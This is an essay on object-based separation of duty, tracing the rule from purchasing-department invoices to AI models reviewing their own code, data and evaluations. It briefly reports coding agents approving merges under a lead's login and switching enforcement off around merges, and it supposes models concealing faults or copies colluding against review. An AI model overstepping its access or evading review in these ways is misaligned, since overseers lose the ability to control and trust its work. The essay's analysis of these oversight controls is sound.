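# Object-based separation of duty as a rule against AI systems reviewing their own outputs

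## Separation of duty and the problem of AI reviewing its own work

Separation of duty is a security principle that splits a sensitive task so that no one person can complete it alone. Merchants and accountants used it long before computers existed, and since the 1970s computer scientists have built it into access control, the software that controls who may do what to which records. One variant, object-based separation of duty, dates from 1990 and bars an actor from acting on a target it has previously acted on. For example, someone who wrote an invoice may approve other invoices but not that one. AI systems may give this variant a new use, because they now both produce and check work, often with the same model doing both.

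In an example from UT Austin lecture slides, a programmer asks a coding agent (a program in which a language model edits files and runs commands) to repair a web service. The service stores recent results so that it can answer faster, but it files them under labels that omit the customer's identity, so one customer can receive another's data. The agent edits the file, adds a test, runs all the tests and reports that the fix is correct. Suppose the programmer then opens a second session of the same model, with nothing carried over from the first, and asks it to review the change. If the second session approves, the change formally has an author and a reviewer, but it is much less clear that two parties have looked at it.

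This is common practice. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, recommends a "Writer/Reviewer" pattern of this kind in the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, saying that a fresh context "won't be biased toward code it just wrote". *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes a second agent that reviews each change in a fresh context, after which a classifier decides whether zero, one or two people must also approve it. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey, sponsored by a code-review vendor, in which 47% of respondents said that their organisations rely on coding agents to review code those agents wrote.

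### Why organisations divide tasks

The standard illustration is the purchase order. An employee who can both create and approve orders can invent one, approve it and pocket the money. Simon and Zurko (1997) observe in *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments* that if the two steps belong to different employees, the fraud needs a conspiracy of at least two people, which carries a much higher risk of disclosure and capture.

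Separation of duty guards against error as well as fraud. In 1973 the computer scientist Roger Needham compared the principle to a lock that needs two keys, which no single accident, deception or breach of trust can open. David Clark and David Wilson, whose 1987 paper on commercial security policy made the principle central to the field, treated it as one of two main mechanisms against fraud and error. The other was the "well-formed transaction", which keeps the records inside a computer consistent with one another. Consistent records can still be false, because a computer has no direct view of the warehouse and cannot check whether the goods on an invoice ever arrived. Clark and Wilson therefore proposed dividing the operation into parts and giving each part to a different person. One person orders the goods, another matches the invoice to the order, another confirms that the goods came,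 and another authorises payment. A wrong entry at one step, whether deliberate or accidental, is then checked against what somebody else saw.

An organisation may not need a different person for every step. In *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, Li, Tripunitara and Bizri suggest a looser policy for the same four steps, under which at least three people must take part and the person who orders the goods must not also authorise payment.

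Auditors still check for both error and fraud. The Texas Comptroller's *Statewide Desk Audit* (2025) examined whether state agencies divided duties to prevent or detect errors and to prevent fraud, and looked for transactions that one person had both entered and released. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) calls the practice "segregation of duties" and defines it as ensuring that one individual does not control all critical stages of a process.

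Guarding against fraud and guarding against error require different qualities in the second person. To guard against fraud, the colleague needs interests of their own and a reason to refuse. To guard against error, the colleague needs a separate view of the matter, which can come from other information or other habits of attention. A human colleague usually brings some of each, so an organisation seldom has to ask which one it is relying on, but it does have to ask when the reviewer is a second copy of a model.

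### Roles, actors and two ways of separating them

Simon and Zurko define most of the access control terms used here. An action is an operation such as creating or approving. A target is the item acted on, such as a particular order. A role, such as "order approver", links a group of users to the actions they may perform and the targets they may perform them on. A principal is an authenticated identity, such as a login or a key. The actor is the party whose duties the organisation wants to separate, which in the original papers is always a person.

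One actor may hold several principals, such as logins. An employee with two logins could create an order under one and approve it under the other, and software that compared only logins would not detect the conflict. Duties therefore have to be separated, in Simon and Zurko's words, "between users, not just principals". Their authorisation toolkit, Adage, let an administrator group a person's logins under one actor, but they conceded that the system could not verify that the grouping was complete, so the administrator had to establish that by other means.

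Static separation of duty restricts only which roles a person may hold. If "order creator" and "order approver" exclude each other, nobody in one role can ever take the other. The rule is easy to enforce because it requires only membership lists, but Simon and Zurko judge it too rigid for how organisations actually run.

Under dynamic separation, a person may hold two roles but may not use both on the same item. Sandhu (1990), in *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems*, gives a clear example. A clerk prepares a payment voucher, a supervisor approves it, and a clerk issues the cheque. A clerk may prepare some vouchers and issue cheques for others, but may not do both for the same voucher. A supervisor may also fill in for an absent clerk, provided that he does not then approve the voucher he prepared. Small offices could hardly work without this flexibility, but it requires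 keeping track of who did what to each voucher.

A record of users' past actions matters even when roles appear safely separated. Li and colleagues describe a user, Bob, who places an order, then loses permission to order and gains permission to authorise payments. He can now authorise payment for his own order, though he never held both permissions at once.

The word "dynamic" also has a weaker sense, which is easy to confuse with Sandhu's. The American standard for role-based access control uses it for a rule that stops a user from activating two conflicting roles in one session (one period of logged-in work). Li and colleagues argue that this rule does not enforce separation of duty at all, because a user can complete the first half of a task in one session and the second half in another.

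### Models, sessions and identities

A language model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are set by training and determine how the model continues any text it is given. Anyone who has the weights can copy them exactly and run many copies at once. The weights do not change in ordinary use, so the model retains nothing from one conversation to the next unless other software saves notes and supplies them later.

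Beyond its weights, the model has only its context to work from, which is the text in front of it at a given moment. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's documentation, the context holds every message in the conversation, every file the model has read and the output of every command. A session is one such conversation, but its boundaries are loose. A user can clear the context between tasks or resume an old session later, and a session can start subagents, which are helper runs that work in their own contexts and report back. A fresh context is a new conversation in which the work does not appear as the reviewing model's own output.

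An agent product is the software around a model that gives it tools, permissions and a name. Claude Code is one example. GitHub, the site where many programmers store and review code, sells others under the name Copilot. A model judge is a language model used to score or compare outputs. It need not be a special model, since the same weights can generate an answer and then grade it under different instructions.

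One set of weights can therefore run a chat window, a coding agent, a review tool and a judge at the same time, each with its own login. GitHub (2026) announced that Copilot code review now gives full reviews to changes that Copilot's own coding agent wrote, but we can't tell from the shared product name whether the same weights did both jobs. A person and an agent can also share one login. At one fintech startup, Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, found 71 merged changes whose only approval came from a coding agent using the technical lead's login, and the platform recorded each as an ordinary approval by the lead. Even two models with different names may be related, since a model family, the models of one developer, can share weights, data or training methods.

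Li and colleagues found that per-session rules let a user close one session, open another, and approve their own work. The same loophole seems to exist when a model reviews its own output in a fresh context. But unlike a clerk who logs in again and still remembers the voucher, the model has no memory of the earlier session, and defenders of fresh-context review count that as its whole benefit. The objection to per-session rules therefore applies in form, but how much of it applies in substance is an open question.

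Self-review is the review of an output by the model that produced it or by a copy of that model. It arises with code, training data and evaluations. Code is usually reviewed as a pull request, a proposed change that somebody must accept before it joins the main version of a program. The model that wrote the change may also review it. With training data, a model may both write examples and decide which are good enough to train a later model on, so its mistakes can pass into the later model. Evaluations test what a model can do or how it behaves, and if the tested model also grades the answers, its grading errors mislead people about the model.

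### Three ways for a check to fail

A bad change can get past its reviewer because somebody wanted it to. Among people, an example is a false purchase order. With AI, a person could use an agent to obtain an approval that colleagues would have refused, or a model could conceal a failure or insert something harmful. Separation of duty makes such conduct harder by requiring a conspiracy. Clark and Wilson proposed strengthening it by choosing the people for each operation at random, so that a would-be fraudster could not count on drawing an accomplice. That safeguard assumes that the people in the pool differ. Two copies of a model might be inclined to act the same way without communicating, and choosing at random from a pool of copies would change little.

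A reviewer can be biased towards its own work without bad intent. It is able to recognise a fault but judges it too kindly. When a model reviews its change in the same conversation where it made the change, its earlier choices remain in context and, in the words of a second set of slides from UT Austin, "agreement is the easy continuation". Researchers distinguish two forms of this bias. Self-attribution bias is a tendency to rate the same item more favourably when the conversation presents it as the model's own work. Self-preference is a model judge's tendency to rate its own outputs above others of equal quality, and it may not depend on that label. A fresh context removes the label but leaves the output's wording and style unchanged.

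A reviewer that shares the author's blind spot is willing to object but doesn't see the fault. Suppose the web service also stores results through a nightly job, and the first session never considered it. A second session with the same weights may well miss it too. In a hypothetical case, ten changes in a hundred contain a fault their author missed, and a reviewer overlooks one fault in five. About two faulty changes get through if the reviewer's oversights are unrelated to the author's, but all ten get through if the reviewer overlooks exactly what the author overlooked, even when it starts with a fresh context.

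The Texas slides recommend a different remedy for each of these last two failures. To counter anchoring on one's own diagnosis, they suggest a fresh start from the finished change, and to counter a blind spot in the model family, they suggest a different model. They also warn that a new context is "not automatically smarter". This reasoning is sensible, but the slides offer it as teaching advice, not as a measured result. Models from different developers may also share blind spots because they learned from much of the same text.

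### What a rule for AI has to settle

To apply object-based separation of duty, an organisation must first decide who counts as the actor. It could be the session, the account, the product, the model or the company that made the model, among others, and each choice permits reviews that another forbids. The problem is older than language models. Sandhu considered a payment system in which programs, not clerks, decide whether to approve payments. He wanted separate programs to prepare, approve and issue them, and a rule that no single programmer could modify all three. This moved the separation from the people who run the process to the people who write the programs. He rejected the argument that splitting the process into steps brought no benefit and that one program could do everything as long as its programmer did not operate it. It is not obvious whether a model is more like the program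 or the clerk.

The rule must also define what counts as the same object. A voucher stays the same as it moves from desk to desk, but code changes between reviews, and someone may copy or paraphrase a training example until no sentence of the original remains. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes one convention, in which Copilot's approval lapses if the author then adds new commits (saved changes).

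Writing a change clearly counts as acting on a target, but suggesting a correction that the author adopts word for word is harder to classify. In the loop Anthropic describes, a reviewing subagent reports gaps, the original session repairs them, and another review follows. Under the strictest reading of the rule, a reviewer may not act twice on the same target, so the same reviewer would be forbidden from checking the repair unless the repaired version counts as a new target.

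Object-based separation of duty depends on a history record of which actor performed which action on which target. Sandhu noted that a paper form carries its own history in its signatures, whereas a database usually keeps the item in one place and the log in another. Simon and Zurko described the record as a three-dimensional table of principals, actions and targets. Such a table lists logins, and a login may not identify a model, let alone a session. At the startup Manji studied, agents gave approvals through the lead's account, and the records could not show who had decided on any of them. Agents there also switched enforcement off around individual merges, so it matters who has access to the controls as well as who appears in the log.

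Even a clear and enforceable rule is useless if the separate reviewer catches nothing that the author would have missed. The number of objections is a poor measure of this benefit because, as Anthropic warns its users, a reviewer told to find gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound. A fair comparison keeps the item and the instructions fixed, changes only the reviewer or what the reviewer can see about authorship, and counts both the faults the reviewer catches and the sound work the reviewer wrongly rejects. It also has to account for the extra effort of a second review, since the original session might have found something too if it had looked again.

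## An invoice in a purchasing department: how the rule was stated and formalised

Object-based separation of duty came out of a dispute over whether businesses could use security mechanisms designed for the military. In the 1980s the US Department of Defense judged computer systems by criteria that relied heavily on fixed labels, where the system compares the user's label with the file's. Clark and Wilson argued that commercial records needed different mechanisms. Several researchers replied that the military mechanisms would do if administrators applied them properly. Nash and Poland countered in *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty* (1990) with the example of a purchasing department whose ordinary working practices those mechanisms could not enforce on their own.

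### The invoice and the two-part rule

The department enters each invoice into its system, verifies that the goods arrived and that the price matches what the supplier agreed, and then authorises the payment. The staff are data entry clerks, purchasing officers and supervisors, so the obvious policy gives each group one of these three steps and bars it from the other two.

Nash and Poland objected that offices do not run like this. When unprocessed paper piles up, a purchasing officer with time to spare enters invoices too, and a supervisor may take over verifying a complicated one. They remarked that, as customers, they would find a supervisor exceedingly unhelpful if he refused to answer an inquiry because company rules barred supervisors from clerical work. Even so, a data entry clerk never authorises a payment, an officer never verifies an invoice he entered, and a supervisor never authorises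 payment on an invoice he verified.

Their rule, which they named "object based separation of duty", lets a user carry out a transaction on a data item only if the user has authority for that type of transaction on that item and has "executed no other transaction upon that data item". The first condition stops clerks from handling payments. The second stops an officer from verifying an invoice that he entered, but any other officer may verify it.

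The military-style proposals failed on this case largely because they checked roles. Theodore Lee, for example, suggested labelling each transaction with the roles that could perform it. An administrator who wanted officers to help with data entry would have to put the officer role on both "enter" and "verify", and one officer could then do both to the same invoice. The administrator could prevent that only by banning officers from data entry. But Nash and Poland pointed out that the separation would be adequate even if officers entered data, as long as a different officer or supervisor verified the invoice.

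The phrase "no other transaction" could cover every earlier transaction, so that nobody handles the same invoice twice, or only transactions of another type, so that an officer who entered an invoice may go back and correct the entry. The choice of reading hardly matters for an invoice, which usually passes through each step once. But code goes back and forth between author and reviewer, so the choice determines how many people a team needs.

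### A label with one name for each step

Nash and Poland proposed keeping the history record on the item itself. Each user has a list of the transaction types they may perform. Each invoice receives a label when someone creates it, with one field for every transaction type in the system. This is practical because commercial systems have fairly few types. A field starts as "not permitted" if that type of transaction does not apply to the invoice, or "not yet executed" if it does. When a user completes a transaction, the system replaces the marker in that field with their user ID.

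Before each transaction, the system checks that the transaction type is on the user's list, that the label permits it for this item, and that the user's ID is not recorded against any other type. After an officer enters an invoice, its "enter" field holds her ID and the other two fields read "not yet executed". If she then asks to verify the invoice, the system refuses because her ID is recorded against a different type. This check follows the looser reading of the rule, since it does not stop her from entering the invoice again.

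The label also keeps the steps in order, because the system can refuse a payment while the "verify" field still reads "not yet executed". If somebody changes the data in a way that invalidates earlier steps, the system resets their fields to "not yet executed" and staff must repeat the steps. For example, if an officer corrects the price on a verified invoice, staff must verify it again. GitHub's rule that new commits cancel Copilot's approval has the same effect.

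Strict rules can also bring work to a halt. Suppose a supervisor entered an invoice in the morning, an officer verified it, and at lunchtime the supervisor is the only person present who may authorise payments. The rule forbids her to authorise this one. Nash and Poland expected staff in this position to break the rules rather than wait, for example by borrowing a colleague's password. They therefore allowed a colleague to rerun the original step without changing any data. A clerk repeats the entry, the clerk's ID replaces the supervisor's in the "enter" field, and the supervisor can then authorise the payment. They compared this to crossing out a signature on a document so that somebody else can sign and take over the responsibility.

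Under a literal reading of the two-part rule, the supervisor has still executed another transaction on the invoice. Re-signing preserves accountability, because the clerk now answers for the entry and a fraud would need the clerk's cooperation. How well it protects against error depends on how carefully the clerk reads the invoice. If the clerk signs without looking, the label shows a different name but nobody new has examined the entry. The officer's verification still provides a check on this invoice, but a code change with only an author and a reviewer has no third person to provide one. If a colleague re-signs as the author without reading the code, the real author is then allowed to review it, and the label will show two names for work that only one person has seen.

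Nash and Poland reported that the label was simple to implement, took few resources to run and was very effective in practice. Their paper also describes the RGL250, a commercial product that did not use the rule. This hand-held device produced authentication codes for payment instructions sent between financial institutions. A clerk typed in an instruction, and two officers, one from a "Green" team and one from a "Yellow" team, had to approve it. Clerks did not log in, and the device did not stop an officer from typing an instruction and then approving it. Several thousand units were in use, and auditors widely accepted them.

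The manufacturer suggested that in a small branch one of the managers could also act as an authorising officer, giving one person two identities on the device. Nash and Poland supposed that some security authorities accepted this because nobody could hide an improper switch of roles in so small an office. Much of the protection then came from colleagues who could see who was doing what. Colleagues can't watch a software account in the same way, which is one reason why the identity of the actor is harder to settle for AI.

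### A strict sentence and looser rules

Seven years later Simon and Zurko catalogued the variants of separation of duty that other researchers had described, and credited the object-based one to Nash and Poland. They took the strict reading, which makes no exception for a user repeating the same kind of action. They wrote that the 1990 proposal "forced every transaction against an object to be by a different user", and defined the rule as "no user may act upon a target that that user has previously acted upon". They also saw a drawback in that the rule stops a user from performing a second action on an object even when the action makes sense and the organisation's policy allows it.

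Simon and Zurko's rules for tellers and auditors in their Adage toolkit, numbered (4) and (5), are looser than the strict sentence. A member of the teller team may perform teller actions on a target if that user never performed auditor actions on it, and the auditor rule is the same with the roles swapped. Both rules check past actions with a test called NEVERDID, and neither prevents a teller from acting on the same target twice as a teller. Adage had another test, NeverUsed, which checks that an actor has never executed any action on a target. That test would have matched the strict sentence, but Simon and Zurko did not use it in these rules. Their list of Adage's features pairs object-based separation with a third test, which requires a different actor from each of several teams. Anyone who cites their paper for the object-based rule therefore has to say which version they mean.

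These tests need a history record that covers every user. In Simon and Zurko's table of principals, actions and targets, each cell holds a single bit. That is enough for NEVERDID, but it doesn't record when the action happened or how often. Suppose that A writes a code change, B reviews it, and A then edits it again. The cell for A's writing already reads "yes", so the edit leaves the table unchanged and nobody can tell from it that B's review is out of date. With the 1990 label, a reset marks the review as out of date, but the label holds only one name per step. To enforce the rule on code, a team needs both the order of events and the full list of names.

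Simon and Zurko preferred a variant they introduced, history-based separation of duty. It combines the object-based rule with operational separation, under which one person's roles may not together cover every action in a business task. Operational separation prevents an employee from doing one step on one order and the remaining steps on others, even though this may be harmless. The history-based rule allows a person to hold roles that cover the whole task and to perform several of its steps on the same target, but not to perform all of them on that target or on the same collection of targets.

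### Attempts to make the definitions exact

Gligor, Gavrila and Ferraiolo (1998) wrote *On the formal definition of separation-of-duty policies and their composition* to remove the ambiguity left by the several informal definitions in circulation. They defined a wide variety of separation properties within a formal model of role-based access control, established how the properties relate to one another, and examined when an organisation can combine them. They concluded that administrators would need new methods and tools to put such policies into practice, even in database systems that already supported roles. A later report by Ferraiolo and Gavrila found that off-the-shelf technology could enforce only a relatively small subset of the policies that people had specified.

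Ahn and Sandhu (1999) criticised the 1998 definitions in *The RSL99 Language for Role-Based Separation of Duty Constraints*. They described the work as a formal version of Simon and Zurko's catalogue, and complained that first-order predicate logic, the standard logic of "for every" and "there exists", made the properties hard to understand. They also pointed out that the definitions did not cover role hierarchies, in which a senior role inherits the permissions of the roles below it, or separation within a single session.

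Ahn and Sandhu also objected that neither paper dealt with what they called conflicting users. A company might not want members of one family to prepare and approve the same purchase order, since relatives can more easily collude. A rule that only compares individuals would allow a husband to approve his wife's order. Ahn and Sandhu let an administrator list sets of conflicting users and then forbid two members of a set from holding conflicting roles. This is broader than necessary, because the couple cannot hold the two roles between them even when they work on different orders. The family example still shows that two parties can satisfy a rule about identity without being independent, and two copies of a model present the same difficulty.

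The language that Ahn and Sandhu offered instead was easier to read, but it could not state the object-based rule. *Role-Based Authorization Constraints Specification*, a fuller version of the work, acknowledges that the language leaves out time and state to keep its meaning simple, and therefore cannot express constraints based on history. It also widens the definition of a user from a human being, as in the 1999 paper, to "a human being or an autonomous agent".

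The name of the rule also changed. *Specifying and Enforcing Constraints in Role-Based Access Control* (Crampton, 2003) used "object-based" for constraints on pairs of objects, such as a rule that no user may ever access both of two given files. A consultancy might want such a rule for the files of two competing clients. The paper's closest match to Nash and Poland's rule is under "permission-based" separation, with the example that no user may both raise and issue a cheque.

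### Why roles alone cannot express the rule

In *A temporal-logic extension of role-based access control covering dynamic separation of duties* (2003), Mossakowski, Drouineaud and Sohr showed that standard role-based access control could not express the rule for Nash and Poland's invoices, although several papers had claimed that it already covered dynamic separation of duty. The standard model covers which permissions each role carries and which roles a user holds and activates, but it does not record what anyone has done.

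In their version of the department, a clerk may enter any invoice, an officer may enter and verify, and a supervisor may do all three steps. The intended policy is that nobody actually performs more than one operation on the same invoice. The model cannot state that somebody performed an operation, so the policy must instead forbid any user from activating roles that together permit two different operations on one invoice. But the supervisor role alone permits three operations on every invoice, so nobody could activate it and the department would have no working supervisors.

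Mossakowski and colleagues showed that dividing the supervisor role into smaller ones does not solve the problem as long as there are fewer roles than permissions, where a permission is one operation on one invoice. With a thousand invoices and three operations, there are 3,000 permissions. A supervisor must be able to exercise any of them, since she may do any one step on any invoice. If there are fewer than 3,000 roles, at least two permissions must share a role.

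If a role's two permissions concern the same invoice, a supervisor who activates the role can perform two operations on that invoice, which violates the policy. If they concern different invoices, she can still violate the policy by activating a second role. Suppose that one role covers both entering invoice 17 and verifying invoice 18. The supervisor may enter invoice 17, so she must be able to activate that role. She may also authorise payment for invoice 18, so she must be able to activate a role that permits that. With both roles active, she can verify and authorise invoice 18, although she has not asked for anything improper.

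The argument assumes that there are fewer roles than permissions, which Mossakowski and colleagues considered reasonable in practice. The assumption seems safe, because to avoid it an administrator would have to create three new roles for every invoice, and roles are meant to spare administrators that kind of work.

The underlying trouble is that the standard model describes what a user could do, whereas the rule depends on what the user has done. Mossakowski and colleagues therefore added a single new element, a statement exec(u, op, obj), which is true if user u executes operation op on object obj in any of the user's sessions. Object-based separation of duty then becomes:

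∀ u, op₁, op₂, obj: (op₁ ≠ op₂ ∧ exec(u, op₁, obj)) ⇒ ¬exec(u, op₂, obj)

In words, no user executes two different operations on the same object. Because exec covers all of a user's sessions, logging out and back in makes no difference. The formula also follows the looser reading of the rule, since it applies only when op₁ and op₂ differ and so does not stop a user from repeating the same operation.

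Mossakowski and colleagues considered their version simpler than the 1998 one, which they said represented history as sequences of system states and needed rather complex formulas. Their formula is simpler because it leaves out time. It treats past, present and future executions alike, so it cannot require that entry come before verification. To express that order, they used temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always in the future" and "at some time in the past". In the temporal version, a user may verify an invoice only if somebody has already entered it, and may authorise payment only if somebody has already verified it. The separation rule then governs permission directly, so a user who executes one operation on an invoice loses the authority to perform the others.

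Even this version lacks the 1990 label's reset. Its condition for payment is that the invoice was verified at some earlier time, which remains true if someone changes the price afterwards. The reset would send the changed invoice back for verification.

### One code change under each version

Suppose A writes a code change, and B reviews it and finds a fault. A fixes the fault, and B reviews the change again. Most teams would consider this a model of good practice, because A never reviews and B never writes. For now, the change counts as one target throughout. If the fixed version counted as a new target, every count below would restart from zero.

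Simon and Zurko's strict wording forbids this exchange. A and B have both acted on the change already, so neither can fix it. A third programmer has to make the fix, and a fourth has to review it. Every further round of fixing and reviewing takes two more people who have not seen the code before. The rule is meant to improve checking, but it would exclude the reviewer who found the fault and is well placed to judge whether the fix works.

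Under the NEVERDID rules, two people can complete the exchange, however many rounds it takes. An administrator puts writing and fixing in one group of actions and reviewing in another. A may fix the change because A has never reviewed it, and B may review it again because B has never written any of it.

The 2003 formula gives the same answer only if a fix counts as the same operation as the original writing. If the system records "write" and "fix" as different operations, A may not do both. A third programmer must make the fix before B may repeat the review, making three people in total. If the system also has a separate name for a second review, the total rises to four. This happens because the formula compares single operations, whereas Simon and Zurko's rules compare groups of actions. Anyone who applies the formula to code should therefore define operations broadly, or the number of people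 required will depend on how a programmer named the commands.

The table gives the result for each version, counting a fix as writing. The last column covers a different case, in which a colleague edits the change A wrote and A then asks to review it.

| Version | Fewest people for write, review, fix, second review | May A review after a colleague's edit? |
|---|---|---|
| Label of Nash and Poland | Two | Yes |
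| Strict sentence of Simon and Zurko | Four | No |
| Their NEVERDID rules (4) and (5) | Two | No |
| Their history-based rule, with merging as a third step | One, if someone else merges | Yes, if someone else merges |
| Their rule (7) for purchase orders | Two | Yes |
| Formula of Mossakowski and colleagues | Two | No |

### How an author can still become the reviewer

Under the label, an author can become the reviewer because each field holds only one ID. When a colleague edits A's change, the colleague's ID replaces A's in the "write" field, and the system clears the "review" field because the code has changed. A's ID is no longer on the label, so the system finds no conflict if A asks to review the change, even if A wrote two hundred lines and the colleague corrected one. The mechanism is therefore weaker than the two-part rule it was meant to enforce, under which A could not review the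 change after executing another transaction on the item.

Here the colleague may have looked at only one line and may not know that A's name has disappeared, whereas in re-signing a colleague knowingly takes over responsibility for the whole entry. The simplest repair is to let each field hold a list of everyone who has performed that step. Nash and Poland mentioned that a system could maintain a complete, constantly updated set of permitted combinations of user, transaction and data, but they chose the label because they thought it simpler and more efficient in many circumstances.

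A later design has a similar weakness. Crampton believed that a full history record would not scale to large applications, and proposed giving each user a blacklist of forbidden actions. When a user raises a cheque, the system adds "issue this cheque" to that user's blacklist. Once somebody else has issued the cheque, the system deletes the entry to keep the list short. This is safe for a cheque, because nobody will issue it again, but code under review is seldom finished. If a team applied the same clean-up to code, B's first review would delete the entry that stopped A from reviewing. If a colleague then made the fix, nothing would restore the entry, and A could do the second review.

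History-based separation allows self-review more openly. Suppose a team defines its task as writing, reviewing and merging a change. A may write and review the change if B merges it, because A has performed only two of the three steps. If merging means pressing a button on an approved change, nobody but A has examined the code. In the purchasing department, the same rule would let an officer enter and verify an invoice as long as a supervisor paid it, which Nash and Poland wrote never happens.

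Whether this matters depends on how the organisation defines the task. If the task consists only of writing and reviewing, the history-based rule bars A from reviewing, because A would then have performed the whole task. Mossakowski and colleagues also wrote out the history-based rule in logic, and with exactly two operations it is equivalent to their object-based formula. Each step an administrator adds makes the rule weaker, because somebody else can satisfy it by performing that step. A team that adds a formal sign-off to tighten control could therefore end up permitting self-review under this rule.

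Simon and Zurko's rule (7), which governs the approval of purchase orders, fails for a different reason. Its condition begins "OTHER(C) HASDONE", where C is the team of people who may create orders. A user may approve an order if a member of that team other than the user has created it. Simon and Zurko say this means that somebody other than the creator must approve the order, which is true if every order has one creator.

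Code often has several authors. If A and a colleague have both written parts of a change, either of them meets the condition for approving it, because another member of the team has also written to the target. The rule checks only that somebody else contributed. It should check that the approver did not, which a NEVERDID test on writing would do by looking at the approver's own past actions.

Simon and Zurko added a NEVERDID test in rule (9), which they wrote for orders that need two approvals. The test checks whether someone has already approved the order, so one person can't supply both approvals. Applied to code, it would still let the co-author approve the change, and if B had approved the change before A edited it, B could not approve the corrected version.

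## Versions, copies and paraphrases: three systems that decide what the same target is

Nash and Poland could take the identity of an invoice for granted, because an invoice keeps one number from entry to payment, and a rule that relies on such a number is easy to build. *Caching and Auditing in the RPPM Model* (2014) describes a very simple version that follows the strict reading of object-based separation of duty. A category called "seen" matches any user who has performed any action on an object, and a single line of policy denies that category every further action on it.

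The mechanism assumes that the system can identify when two requests concern the same object. This is often the hard part for code and documents, which people and models revise, copy and paraphrase. A course grading system from 2012 traces a piece of homework back through its earlier versions. Two agent systems from 2026 define the object more narrowly, ContextNest as one version of one document and L3M as exact bytes.

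### Tracing homework back through its versions

Nguyen, Park and Sandhu, in *Dependency Path Patterns as the Foundation of Access Control in Provenance-aware Systems*, describe an online course in which one student submits homework, a team-mate revises it and a professor grades it. Each step produces a new object, so there are three versions. The system records the steps in a provenance graph, which links users, actions and objects by three kinds of edge. "wasGeneratedBy" runs from an object to the action that produced it, "used" runs from an action to the object it took as input, and "wasControlledBy" runs from an action to the user who performed it. The edges all point back in time, so a search that starts at the graded homework can follow them to its origin:

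version 3 → grade → version 2 → revise → version 1 → submit → first student

An administrator can name a pattern of edges and then use the name in policies. The pattern for "isAuthoredBy" is:

`(wasGeneratedBy(grade).used)? . (wasGeneratedBy(revise).used)* . wasGeneratedBy(submit) . wasControlledBy`

The question mark means "once or not at all" and the asterisk means "any number of times". The search goes back past the grading, if there was one, then past any revisions, to the student who made the first submission. Nguyen and colleagues used the pattern to let only that student open the graded homework.

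To bar a conflicted grader, an administrator can reverse the test and refuse anyone whom the search returns. But "isAuthoredBy" returns only the first student, so the team-mate could still grade work that he had revised. The bar needs a pattern that picks up every contributor:

`(wasGeneratedBy.used)* . wasGeneratedBy(revise or submit) . wasControlledBy`

This search returns both students whether it starts from version 2 or version 3. From version 3 it does not return the professor, so she may correct her own grade, as the looser reading of the rule allows. The graph also avoids a weakness of the 1990 label, where a colleague's edit replaced the author's name. In the graph, an edit adds a step to the path and the author stays at the end of it.

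Nguyen, Park and Sandhu (2013), in *A Provenance-based Access Control Model for Dynamic Separation of Duties*, applied this tracing to separation of duty. They explain the object-based rule with a student who may review other people's homework but not the homework he submitted. None of their four sample policies includes that rule. The sample they label object-based does something close to the reverse, since it lets a user replace a piece of homework only if the same user uploaded it. Another sample checks that the homework has been submitted and not yet graded before anyone reviews it, but does not check who the reviewer is. An administrator who copies the object-based sample unchanged to exclude authors from an action will instead reserve the action for them. The model can express the intended rule if the administrator changes "among" to "not among" in that sample.

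Unlike an earlier version, the 2013 model also links each session to its user. It records the user, the active role and the time with each action, because one session may use different roles for different actions. This would also suit a coding agent whose user switches models partway through a session, since each action could carry the name and version of the model that performed it. But other software would have to supply that information, because Nguyen and colleagues assume that the provenance has already been captured. If two accounts run the same model and the log holds only account names, the graph will show two users but not that they share a model.

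Tracing itself seems fast enough. In tests on simulated homework records, a decision took 0.718 seconds when it required following a chain of 12,000 edges through successive versions, and 0.069 seconds when it required checking 12,000 edges fanning out from a single object.

Missing edges are a bigger problem. If a student retypes a friend's homework and uploads it as new, the log shows an upload with no input, and the search stops there. The 2012 paper acknowledges that software cannot compute some dependencies, so people have to declare them by hand. Nguyen and colleagues considered letting a declaration add a link or cancel one the system had computed, but left open who should have that authority. This matters for separation of duty because an author who could cancel the link to his own earlier work could then review it. Sun, Park and colleagues (2016) wrote in *A Provenance-Aware Access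 Control Framework with Typed Provenance* that it was still unclear how to specify such policies efficiently, or how to enforce them on complex graphs that a system can capture only while it runs.

### A set of data as the target

A conflict can also involve two objects, neither of which derives from the other. An employee who changes a supplier's bank details and then approves that supplier's invoice can divert the payment, although he has acted only once on each record. Colantonio, Di Pietro and Ocello (2008), in *An Activity-Based Model for Separation of Duty*, cover this case by applying the rule to a "SoD domain", a set of data on which no single user should complete conflicting activities. A domain can be as small as one row of a database table or as large as all the data an application handles. Domains may overlap, since the same record can matter to more than one process.

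Colantonio and colleagues warned that defining a domain for each object could become too complex to manage, and thought one domain per application would usually be enough. They tried this at a large private company with 90,287 users and 67 applications. Business staff listed 437 pairs of conflicting activities, IT staff linked activities to permissions, and software worked out the rest, including about four million conflicting pairs of roles that people would otherwise have had to specify. The analysis flagged 7,047 users, about 8%, whose permissions let them perform conflicting activities.

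That figure counts what people could do, because the test covered only static conflicts and did not use any history of actions. It also shows the drawback of a large domain, in which a purchasing officer who enters some invoices and verifies different ones looks the same as one who verifies invoices he entered himself, so the company has to restrict both or neither. Nash and Poland proposed the object-based rule to tell those two officers apart.

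The idea of a domain is still useful for code. A model that wrote a function has a conflict of interest in reviewing the tests for that function, even if another model wrote them. A rule applied to single files would allow that review, but a rule applied to a domain containing both the function and its tests would prevent it.

### ContextNest: the author of a version may not publish it

ContextNest is a specification, with working software, for managing the documents that AI agents consult, such as company policies and technical instructions. Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues (2026) designed it to stop agents from acting on outdated or unapproved documents. It keeps documents and their version histories in a folder called a "vault". Each document is either a draft or published, and agents receive only published text.

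In the system's "governed" mode, the principal who publishes a version of a document must differ from that version's author. This applies even to users in the Reviewer role, who may approve other people's work. The target is therefore one version of one document, and the rule compares the publisher's name with the author's.

The software enforces the rule in the programming interface that changes a document's status, so users cannot get round it by modifying the screen or program they use to send the request. But the rule is off by default. A new vault starts in "ungoverned" mode, which approves documents on creation. An administrator can switch modes by changing one line, and the history keeps the earlier automatic approvals. Some implementations can also omit the rule. A simple program that reads the vault from disk can check whether a document is published, but it does not have to check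 who approved it.

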